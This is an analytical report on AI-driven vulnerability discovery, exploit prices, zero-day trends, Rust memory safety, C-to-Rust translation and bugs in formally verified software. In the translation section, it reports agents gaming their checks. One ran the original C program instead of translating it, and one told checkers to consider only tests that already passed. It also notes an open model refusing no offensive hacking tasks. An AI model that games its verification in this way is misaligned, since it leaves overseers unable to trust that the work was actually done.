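No one seems to have published a collision rate for AI systems that search independently. The results of DARPA's final are a rough substitute. Dividing the seven systems' combined total by the number of distinct flaws gives an average of between two and three systems triggering each flaw that any of them found. But the contest's shared harnesses and deliberately easy flaws raise that average. The overlap of 25% to 60% between Google's agent and its fuzzer on V8 comes from more ordinary conditions.

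An attacker may not have to search independently. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploitable flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch came out. The agents knew from a rumour where to look, so this isn't a collision in the usual sense. But it means that a careless remark or a hurried meeting of maintainers can make a secret flaw much easier to find.

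Sellers of exploits have begun to worry that automated bug-finding will shorten the life of their exploits. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) proposes the term "half-day" to describe an exploit for a still-unpatched flaw in software that the leading AI models search heavily. It argues that buyers should expect such an exploit to stop working sooner. The claim is not based on measurement, but it comes from people who know the market.

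Some older evidence suggests that patching makes attackers' searches harder. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) covers Chromium and Firefox and treats a flaw's chance of rediscovery as a sign of how easy it is to find. It concludes that discovery and patching have a clear benefit because the remaining flaws are harder to find. But the paper predates today's models, and a flaw that was hard for people to find in 2023 may be easy for an agent now.

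More collisions, where two parties independently find the same flaw, help the public if the second finder is a maintainer. If it is another attacker, the first attacker's exploit keeps working and two attackers can now use the flaw. As AI searches improve, a government that keeps a flaw secret for its spies therefore takes a bigger risk that another attacker will find it.

### What do buyers offer, and what do they pay?

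Brokers buy exploits from their developers and resell them, mainly to governments. Some publish their maximum prices. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the broker Zerodium raised its top offer for an iPhone exploit from $500,000 to $1.5 million in September 2016. Three years later, Zerodium was offering up to $2.5 million for a complete attack on an Android phone. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, pointed out that Zerodium had just cut its price for the iPhone equivalent from $2.5 million to $2 million. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million.

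Phone makers also pay for flaws so they can fix them. According to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025), Apple offers $2 million for a "zero-click" exploit, which works without the victim doing anything. Apple also doubled its maximum reward for attacks on a nearby phone through its radio connections, to $1 million.

These are advertised prices, and few people receive them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) sorts price evidence into eight grades and accepts only the top four as proof of a sale. Zerodium's $2.5 million and Operation Zero's $20 million don't qualify, but the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth received for its method of unlocking the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone does. *What Is a Bug Worth?* makes the same distinction and compares Operation Zero's $20 million with the US criminal case of a seller named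 Williams. It also puts middlemen's commission at around 15–17%. Prices are far lower in public contests, where the organisers announce what they pay. SecurityWeek reports that Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 paid $1.2 million in total for exploits against phones, printers, smart speakers and other products.

Published offers can also be too low. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage of the RAND report that puts one research firm's prices at three to five times those on Zerodium's list. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive said its rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed and just hadn't updated them. He had an interest in making $20 million look normal, but the point is plausible. A jump from one broker's old list to another's new one is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend. Zerodium's lists are more comparable with each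 other, and they show a fivefold rise for the most expensive phone exploit between 2016 and 2019.

A price can rise because exploits have become harder to produce or because more people want them. SecurityWeek favours the first explanation for phones, because a single flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone and attackers need a chain of several. CERT-EU similarly thought that the price of Android exploits might have risen because Android's security had improved. AISLE argues that prices would have fallen if AI had made valuable flaws plentiful, and that an exploit is worth millions only while few people know about it. But most of the offers it relies on were made before AI searches became much better in 2026. Demand was also growing at the time, as companies that sell spyware to governments brought in customers who could never have developed such attacks themselves.

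Higher prices alone can't show whether exploits have become harder to make or demand for them has grown. The number of exploits attackers use can help distinguish the two, because it should fall if exploits are harder to make and demand hasn't changed, but rise if demand has grown and the difficulty hasn't changed.

### How many zero-days do defenders catch?

Google's threat intelligence staff count the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give these totals:

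| Zero-days that attackers used | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phones only | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Used by criminals after money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of flaws that attackers were known to be using before a fix was available has stayed between 60 and 100 a year since 2021. The 90 in 2025 were well under 1% of the flaws that received a CVE number that year, so most fixes remove a flaw that no attacker was known to be using.

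For phones, higher prices and a roughly flat count of flaws used in attacks suggest that difficulty and demand have both grown. The number of attacks may even have fallen, because several of those that Google's staff analysed in 2025 used chains of three or more flaws. Fifteen flaws used in chains of three would make only five attacks, fewer than nine flaws used singly. Part of the rise from nine to 15 also comes from better investigation, as researchers recovered more complete chains than before, when they had sometimes found only one flaw in a chain.

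Browsers seem to have become much harder to attack. They accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. All the attacks that broke out of a browser's sandbox that year went through the operating system or the device's hardware, rather than through a general weakness in the sandbox. Charrier and colleagues credit the browser makers' defences, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the count.

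Attackers have meanwhile moved to easier targets. Business products made up a record 48% of the zero-days in 2025, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment. Many of the flaws came from basic mistakes, such as unchecked input or incomplete permission checks. Attackers like these devices because the devices sit at the edge of a company's network and usually can't run intrusion-detection software. In a later study of public records, RAND found that vulnerabilities in IT infrastructure lasted about 1,100 days on average, longer than in other categories, and inferred that exploits for it cost less to develop. Prices fit this pattern. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists a $30,000 asking price on a forum for an exploit against FortiOS, the system that runs Fortinet's firewalls. That is about 1% of what Zerodium offered for an exploit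 against an Android phone.

A company can make its own product much more expensive to attack without making attacks on its customers any rarer. For example, a spy who wants a firm's email doesn't need a browser exploit if its firewall has a flaw that is cheap to exploit.

The counts include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, which is why Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low. Each flaw also counts once, whether attackers used it against a single dissident or thousands of companies. The latest full year is 2025, before Mythos Preview and the mass searches of 2026, so the counts can't be used to judge whether those searches have helped. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

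### How far behind are the attackers' models?

Attackers already use AI in real operations. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* says Google found a framework called exploit_agent that compares software before and after a patch and builds an exploit without human help. The framework needs a published patch to work from, so it doesn't produce zero-days.

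Searching for new flaws with publicly available models has also become cheap. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Theori's commercial arm, Xint, describes a test in which seven such models tried to find one critical flaw in V8 that was too recent to be in their training data. At first the best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

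The $4.24 covers only the search for a flaw that Xint already knew existed. An attacker also pays for all the searches that find nothing, then has to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit and usually needs another flaw to get out of the browser's sandbox. Xint also sells vulnerability scanning, so it has a reason to alarm potential customers. Even so, the price fell by 90% in about two months. Google can run the same search, and a flaw this easy to find shouldn't stay secret for long in a program that its makers check constantly, though it may last for years in one that nobody checks.

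The companies that run the strongest models can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but they have no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that these were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in the institute's own tests, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

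GLM-5.2 also did not refuse any of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The newsletter interprets the warning to mean that nobody can restrict such abilities to people with good intentions any longer.

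A lag of six or seven months gives defenders only a short head start. Selected defenders got Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if the usual lag applies, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model by October or November. This estimate is rough, because the lag is an average over tests and Mythos Preview may have been unusually far ahead. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in early November, and attackers with similar tools could find many of them. According to Epoch AI, a newer open model, GLM 5.3, has already used Firefox fixes that users had not yet received to create working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

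### Cheaper to find, harder to keep

Prices and observed attacks both indicate that phones and browsers became more expensive to attack up to 2025. They don't show this for software in general, because attackers found enough flaws elsewhere to keep the total about level. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart judged that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. That still seems true of business software and network equipment.

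Offers in the millions are harder to reconcile with a search that costs $4. The two prices come from different years and are for different things, since a broker's customer is buying a complete, reliable attack that few others know about. But both matter to an attacker who needs constant access and so has to replace each exploit when it stops working. If an exploit costs C and lasts L years on average, that access costs roughly C/L a year.

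blkstone quotes a RAND estimate of $50,000–100,000 for most exploits on the government market. At $75,000 and an average life of 6.9 years, the cost is about $11,000 a year. Suppose that AI searches by defenders raise the collision rate to 50% a year. The average life falls to about 1.4 years, and the yearly cost rises to $52,000. If AI also makes each new exploit 90% cheaper, the yearly cost drops to $5,200, less than half of what it was at the start.

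Patching makes attacks more expensive only if it shortens the life of exploits by a larger factor than AI cuts the cost of replacing them. Nobody has measured either factor for 2026, and both will vary by product. Mozilla constantly searches for bugs with AI and releases updates every two weeks, so it may well be shortening the life of exploits by more than AI is cutting their cost. If nobody updates a hospital's firewall, exploits for it last as long as before, while new ones become cheaper to find.

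## How far do memory-safe languages go without proofs?

An attacker can't use a kind of flaw that a program can't contain, however easy exploits become to produce. Memory-safe languages aim to exclude memory errors from programs. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026), who manages DARPA's programme for translating C into Rust, says that such errors account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. Developers don't have to write a specification or a proof to get this protection, because the same rules apply to every program in the language.

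### What the compiler checks and what waits until run time

Under Rust's central rule, ownership, each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when it has finished with that owner. The Windows flaw that MDASH found broke this rule, because two records shared one block of memory and the service released it twice. In Rust, copying the record that way would transfer the block to the new record, and the compiler would reject any later use of the old one. A programmer who needed both records would have to request a full copy, which would give the new record its own block.

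Code can also borrow data without owning it. The compiler allows either any number of read-only borrows or a single borrow that can write, and no borrow may outlast the owner. Suppose a program keeps a reference to the third item in a list and then adds an item. The list may have to move to a larger space, leaving the reference pointing at memory the program has released. A C compiler accepts the equivalent code, but Rust's compiler rejects it if the program uses the reference again.

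These rules add no overhead at run time. But if a position in a buffer comes from a network message, the compiler can't check it in advance, so the program has to check it while running.

| Mistake | What prevents harm in Rust | When |
|---|---|---|
| Using or releasing memory that the program has already released | ownership and borrowing | the program doesn't compile |
| Reading or writing past the end of a buffer | bounds check | the program stops at run time |
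| Arithmetic that overflows | overflow check, normally only in debug builds | the program stops at run time |
| A memory error in an `unsafe` block | mainly the programmer | no guarantee |

Rust programs normally ship without integer overflow checks. If n were 65,535 and a Rust heartbeat parser stored 19 + n in 16 bits, the sum would still wrap round to 18 and pass the length check. The bounds check on the copy would then fail, so the program would stop instead of leaking data.

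An `unsafe` block lets the programmer do things that the compiler can't verify, such as following a raw memory address or calling a C function. The programmer must instead make sure that these operations are valid. Operating systems need such code to control hardware. The memory-safety guarantee for all the safe code in a program therefore depends on its `unsafe` blocks being correct.

### Android since 2019

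Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust. It left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, give these figures:

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
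| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | under 20% | no figure |

The number of memory errors is better evidence than their share of all vulnerabilities. Dividing the number by the share suggests that Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and 150 in 2022, so the share fell partly because other vulnerabilities increased. But the number of memory errors also fell by 84% in five years. In 2022 they made up 36% of all vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones.

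By late 2025, Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million.

The comparison favors Rust in two other ways. In 2022, Google gave the rate of 1,000 for components such as media and Bluetooth, which handle a lot of untrusted data, so it may be too high for C and C++ in general. Researchers have also had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. If flaws last 2.5 years on average and the Rust code is two years old, researchers would have found about 55% of its flaws. Correcting for that would only roughly double Rust's rate, which can't explain a thousandfold gap.

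Only about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as the historical C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory flaws.

Rust also seems to make development easier. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages, but Google didn't assign the work at random, so developers may have chosen Rust for cleaner, newer components.

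### Do old flaws fade away?

Google attributes the fall in memory errors to the half-life of vulnerabilities. People gradually find and fix the old ones, so most of those that remain are in new or recently changed code. If new code stopped adding bugs, the project in the earlier example that settled at 60 bugs would have about four left within a year, with no rewriting beyond the usual fixes.

If flaws last λ years on average and are all equally easy to find, a fraction e^(−t/λ) of them remains after t years. The average for Android and Chromium is about 2.5 years, so new code has 7.4 times the flaw density of five-year-old code. With the four-year average from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the factor is 3.4.

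Android's numbers fell faster than this mechanism can easily explain. Even if nobody had added any unsafe code after 2019, an average life of 2.5 years would have reduced 223 flaws a year to about 30 by 2024. Developers were still adding plenty of C++, yet the projected number was 36. Google had also been improving its fuzzing and had introduced Scudo, a memory allocator that makes many errors harder to exploit. Google acknowledges that such work may have helped but argues that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable shift.

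The decades-old flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD could exist even if the half-life is correct. If flaws last about four years on average, roughly 2% would survive for 16 years and 0.1% for 28, so a program that once had thousands should still have a few.

The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is harder to defend. Suppose old code has 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are easy to find and last 2.5 years on average, and 100 are hard to find and last 50. After ten years, about 16 of the easy flaws and 82 of the hard ones would remain. If all 1,000 lasted 2.5 years on average, only about 18 would remain. Bug reports would have dropped steeply by then because hardly anyone would be finding the hard flaws, but they would jump if a better search method arrived.

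Firefox's record in 2026 looks like this, and Android's might too. In 2022, Android's monthly security bulletins listed about 20 vulnerabilities each. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes ten times as many in one month, though the two counts may not cover the same components. Google's figure of under 20% for memory errors is from a year earlier and may no longer hold.

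Writing new code in a safe language prevents almost all new memory errors, but it doesn't remove the hardest old ones. Developers have to keep patching those, replace the code that contains them or add protection to it.

### Translating C into Rust

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. DARPA started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) with six teams in June 2025 to automate the work. DARPA wants the translated code to match what a skilled Rust developer would write.

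Older C-to-Rust translators follow fixed rules and preserve C's structure, including its raw memory addresses. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents an agent-based translator, reports that about 70% of the lines produced by the rule-based tool C2Rust in its tests were unsafe. Translating a program this way therefore adds little protection. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* (Hong and Ryu, 2025) identifies the same weakness in existing translators generally.

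Language models can restructure the code so the compiler can check it. On *CRUST-Bench*, a set of 100 C projects, OpenAI's o1 solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% when it could see compiler errors and failed tests. *ORBIT* later tried to translate 24 of those projects, mostly larger ones, and 22 of its translations passed their tests with almost no unsafe code. The TRACTOR teams scored between 48.0% and 98.7% on a first set of 150 C programs, averaging 82.2%.

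In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters, which were harder programs. An interpreter runs code written in a language such as JavaScript, and these each had between 6,000 and 23,000 lines of C. The researchers' agents first removed features from each C program one by one until it could do little more than print a greeting. They translated that version, then restored the features one at a time and tested each stage. A translation cost $460 to $1,780, at most about 30 cents a line, and took 28 to 90 hours. A person had to intervene between one and 11 times, for about five minutes each time.

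All six translations passed every test the agents could use, but only 62–92% of the tests they had never seen. AI-written patches overfit to tests in the same way. Few maintainers would accept a replacement that failed even 8% of reasonable tests.

Wang and colleagues also put 20 old vulnerabilities back into a JavaScript interpreter and translated it into Rust. Fourteen disappeared, and four became less dangerous failures, such as running out of memory. The other two remained because they came from code that called itself until it ran out of stack space, which safe Rust doesn't prevent.

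### When is a translation equivalent?

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct if its outputs match those of the C program on every test. The authors stress that this is not a proof. Tests can easily miss small differences. In one program that *ORBIT* translated, the C version did a calculation with 64-bit numbers and the Rust version used 32-bit ones, so the results differed slightly. The official tests caught that mistake, but many old programs have few tests.

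A translation that exactly matched the original program's behaviour would also preserve its vulnerabilities. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer. A longer password overwrites the variable that records whether the login succeeded, so the program can accept a wrong password. Google's Gemini model translated the program into safe Rust that accepts passwords of any length and rejects the wrong ones. That is the right result even though the two programs aren't equivalent, so someone has to decide which behaviour to keep. Okhravi and colleagues leave tests with known undefined behaviour out of the automatic score and assess them separately.

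Agents may also get around the checks. In an experiment without the step-by-step removal of features, one of Wang and colleagues' agents ran the original C program instead of translating it. On a second attempt, the supervising agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. One TRACTOR team produced a safe version of a library function inside an unsafe wrapper, but the wrapper implemented the function itself and never called the safe version.

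Libraries are a particular problem because existing C programs need to call the new version exactly as they called the old one. That requires some unsafe code at the boundary, where the C caller passes raw memory addresses.

A formal proof of equivalence would settle most of these doubts. *Heimdall* (2026) requires one when it converts eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, to Rust. Most translators instead rely on tests or fuzzing, which miss any differences that their inputs don't reveal. *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026) describes a three-year project to translate hundreds of thousands of lines of code for Ubuntu, so Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

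### Cheaper protection for old code

Developers can translate only the parts of a program that read untrusted data, which are the most exposed. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++. Chromium's developers have replaced their parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Google took a similar approach with the Pixel 10's modem after its researchers showed that attackers could take over Pixel modems remotely. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that the company added a Rust component instead of rewriting the modem's software.

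A compiler can also make existing C safer. Fil-C, for example, tracks the memory that each pointer may use and stops the program if a pointer goes outside that memory. Developers usually need to change little of their code, so there is much less risk of altering what the program does. However, the checks slow the program down. Wang and colleagues' translations typically ran 28–51% slower than the C originals, which they consider similar to published results for full memory-safety checks on C. Bounds annotations such as those CodeMender added to libwebp cover fewer errors.

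Some new processors do part of the checking in hardware. Recent Apple devices attach a four-bit tag to each block of memory and to the pointers that may use it, and stop the program if the tags differ. Four bits allow only 16 tags, so if the tags were random, a stray pointer's tag would match about one time in 16. CHERI, a research design, stores exact bounds with each pointer instead. Both methods require new processors, so they can't protect older computers.

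### Memory errors in Rust programs

Android's one potential Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Google fixed it before any public release. Scudo, Android's memory allocator, would have made it unexploitable anyway because it surrounded the buffer with inaccessible memory. Overflowing into that memory caused a crash, which also helped developers notice the flaw.

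Anthropic's public list includes a more serious bug in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust program for running virtual machines. A virtual machine and its host exchange data through a queue. According to Anthropic's entry, the virtual machine could change the queue's size after the device was active and so cause the host to access memory out of bounds. Safe Rust can't make such an access, so it must have happened in unsafe code. But the underlying mistake was using a size that the virtual machine could still change, presumably because Firecracker checked it only at the start.

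The entry for Suricata, which monitors networks for attacks, lists a use of released memory at line 547 of a Rust file. Suricata combines C and Rust, so the fault may be in its C code, which could have released memory that the Rust code was still using. The Rust compiler can't check the C code.

A program that stops safely can still do damage. In November 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare grew past a limit in a Rust program's code, causing an operation to fail. The program handled the result with `unwrap`, which stops the program if an operation doesn't produce a usable value. Much of the web became unavailable for hours, although there was no attacker and no risk to memory. Because other companies depended on the service, handling the error would have been far better than stopping.

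### What would be left to patch or prove?

Of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic had listed publicly by 2 November 2026, 68 (72%) describe memory errors or closely related arithmetic mistakes. The other 27 include four of the ten critical records. The real share of other flaws is probably higher, because Anthropic focused on memory errors in at least one of its searches.

At least 15 of those 27 flaws were in software written mainly in memory-safe languages. Gitea and Temporal, both Go programs, had authorization flaws. In Gitea, a key for one code repository could expose data from another. Ghost, a JavaScript program, let attackers insert their own commands into database queries. The list's separate GitHub advisories include one for gitoxide, a Rust version of Git, which could run an attacker's commands when it updated part of a malicious repository. Among the C and C++ programs, Botan and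 wolfSSL accepted false certificates, and a faithful translation of either into safe Rust would accept them too.

Memory safety would therefore remove most of the flaws that fuzzers and sanitizers are good at finding, and leave many that cause no crash. Developers could still patch these, but their tools would more often have to rely on guesses about what the program was meant to do, which leads to many false alarms.

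In a program like Android's Rust code, a proof of memory safety would mainly have to cover the 4% of code in `unsafe` blocks and the safe code those blocks rely on. This smaller scope is one reason researchers are interested in verified Rust. To rule out the remaining flaws by proof, someone would first have to state the rule the program must follow, for example that a key for one repository never opens another.

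## How many defects remain in formally verified software?

Verified programs still have bugs. A proof rules out only violations of its specification, and only if everything in its trusted base is correct. Several groups have searched verified programs for bugs with the same fuzzers and reviews used on other software. They can't say how many bugs remain, but they have recorded where the known ones were.

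### Random programs against C compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so a compiler bug can break a program whose source is correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They built each program with several compilers, ran the resulting versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard, because compilers may legitimately differ on those.

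The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. Six of its mistranslations came from the front end, which prepares the source code for the later stages and was not covered by the proof. One involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, the part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into the largest possible unsigned number and made the comparison false.

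Two more bugs appeared when a function needed a lot of stack memory. The PowerPC instruction that reserves this memory has only 16 bits for the size, and CompCert's model of the processor left out that limit. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction without contradicting its proof. The next tool in the chain rejected the result, so nobody would have run a wrongly compiled program.

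Csmith also found bugs in the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end code, Csmith found no mistranslations in the early 2011 version in about six years of processor time.

Finding and fixing bugs also worked well. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs from Csmith with successive versions of LLVM. The share LLVM mistranslated was 0.2% in version 1.9, rose above 7% in version 2.4 and fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after its developers fixed dozens of the reported bugs. By then, LLVM was nearly as reliable as CompCert on programs like these. But the programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the low rate doesn't extend to programs that use them.

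### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

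| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code between the verified part and the operating system | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| The protocol itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of Verdi's bugs let a client send two commands in one request, because the server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside the client's text. The client then received one reply too many, and its later requests returned the values of the wrong keys. Another bug lost data because Verdi emptied its old snapshot file before it had safely written the new one. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the code sent messages over UDP, which can drop or duplicate them.

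Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, a serious failure for systems meant to survive crashes. One of these bugs was in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each log entry that a lagging server had missed, and ran out of stack memory if the server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The theorem covered the servers' answers but not their memory use, so the bug didn't contradict it.

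IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that ignores duplicate requests, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include the requirement. Anyone who used such a server for payments might have assumed that the proof ruled out duplicates.

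Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified prototypes and found none, although mature unverified systems have had many. The study is small, and the prototypes had not been through the years of use that expose simpler mistakes.

### seL4's record

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a violation in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since then, through more than 15 years of tests and use.

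A 2009 slide from NICTA, the Australian research institute that built seL4, lists 16 bugs found by testing and 460 found during verification, all of them present before the proof. Of the 460, about 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification, so nearly two-thirds were not coding errors. The slide doesn't show how many bugs testing could have found, because a team writing a proof has less reason to test thoroughly.

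The developers publish a list of the proof's assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Among other things, the proof takes for granted:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel
- that the hardware behaves as the model predicts
- that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly
- that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.

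The proof that programs can't access each other's secret data also doesn't cover timing, so a program might still infer something about that data from how long an operation takes. On some processors, the developers don't need to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks the machine code against the C code.

Bugs have turned up outside the verified part of seL4. The release notes for seL4 (2024) describe a bug that let programs crash the kernel in an unverified multicore configuration. The release notes for seL4 (2025) describe another crash bug, present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, in unverified code for virtual machines on x86 processors.

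seL4 (2026) fixed a crash in July that is harder to classify. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program could ask for cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel didn't check for this. The proof assumes that cache management is correct, so the crash probably doesn't contradict any theorem. But people whose machines crashed would reasonably call it a kernel bug, because the missing check belonged in the kernel.

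The same release fixed several bugs that the developers found while extending the proofs to a configuration for real-time systems. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The verified part is still growing, so the record of zero defects covers different amounts of code in different years.

### SQLite, tested without a proof

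SQLite has no correctness proof, but few programs of its size have had as much testing. Its developers report about 590 lines of test code for every line of the library, and their tests run every branch in the core in both directions. The developers also fuzz SQLite continuously.

Outside researchers have still found bugs in SQLite. In 2015 the security researcher Michał Zalewski found 22 with a fuzzer. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory-safety bug in an extension that the standard fuzzing setup didn't include. The bugs in Verdi were similarly in code that the proof didn't cover.

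The critical flaw that Google reported in 2025 was in the core. A query with too many aggregate terms, such as sums and averages, could corrupt memory. Tests can execute every branch without covering every value, but a proof of memory safety would have had to cover queries of every size.

### Specifications and boundaries

A wrong specification is easier to notice if it makes the theorem false than if it makes the theorem weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but forgets to exclude zero. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof exists and the programmer will find out sooner or later. If the statement is weaker than intended, as with IronFleet's duplicate requests, the proof succeeds and nobody gets a warning.

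Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it was meant to. OpenAI published 290 mathematics results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a buyer who sees software labeled "formally verified" could easily make the same mistake.

Verified code depends on small pieces of code that people have checked only by hand. libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust with verified parts, gave wrong results on some Arm processors until its developers fixed it in late 2025. Those processors lack an instruction that the library uses, and the hand-written substitute was wrong. The proofs had assumed it was correct. An ordinary test on one of those processors would have exposed the error.

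The known failures fall into four groups, though some could go in more than one:

| What went wrong | Earlier example | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete specification | IronFleet allowed duplicate requests | Lean code that doesn't state a paper's main theorem |
| Unverified code next to verified code | Verdi's smuggled commands | lean-zip's archive reader |
| False assumption about the hardware, operating system or language runtime | CompCert's missing 16-bit limit | memory error in Lean's runtime, and probably seL4's cache crash |
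| Error in the proof tool | IronFleet's verifier could approve incorrect programs | Lean's kernel bug |

Both lean-zip examples come from *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which describes a fuzzing test of that verified compression library. The tester first removed every theorem and comment that might have revealed the code was verified, so that the AI agent wouldn't give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. The bug in Lean's runtime affected every version of Lean released up to then, so any Lean program that let an untrusted user choose the size of a read could have had the same flaw.

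### When the proof checker is wrong

Errors in proof tools are the most worrying in principle, because they could make any theorem worthless. Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it.

It was not a real disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug. Data types in Lean can have parameters. If a type never used one of its parameters, the kernel could drop that parameter without checking it while processing a nested definition. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July.

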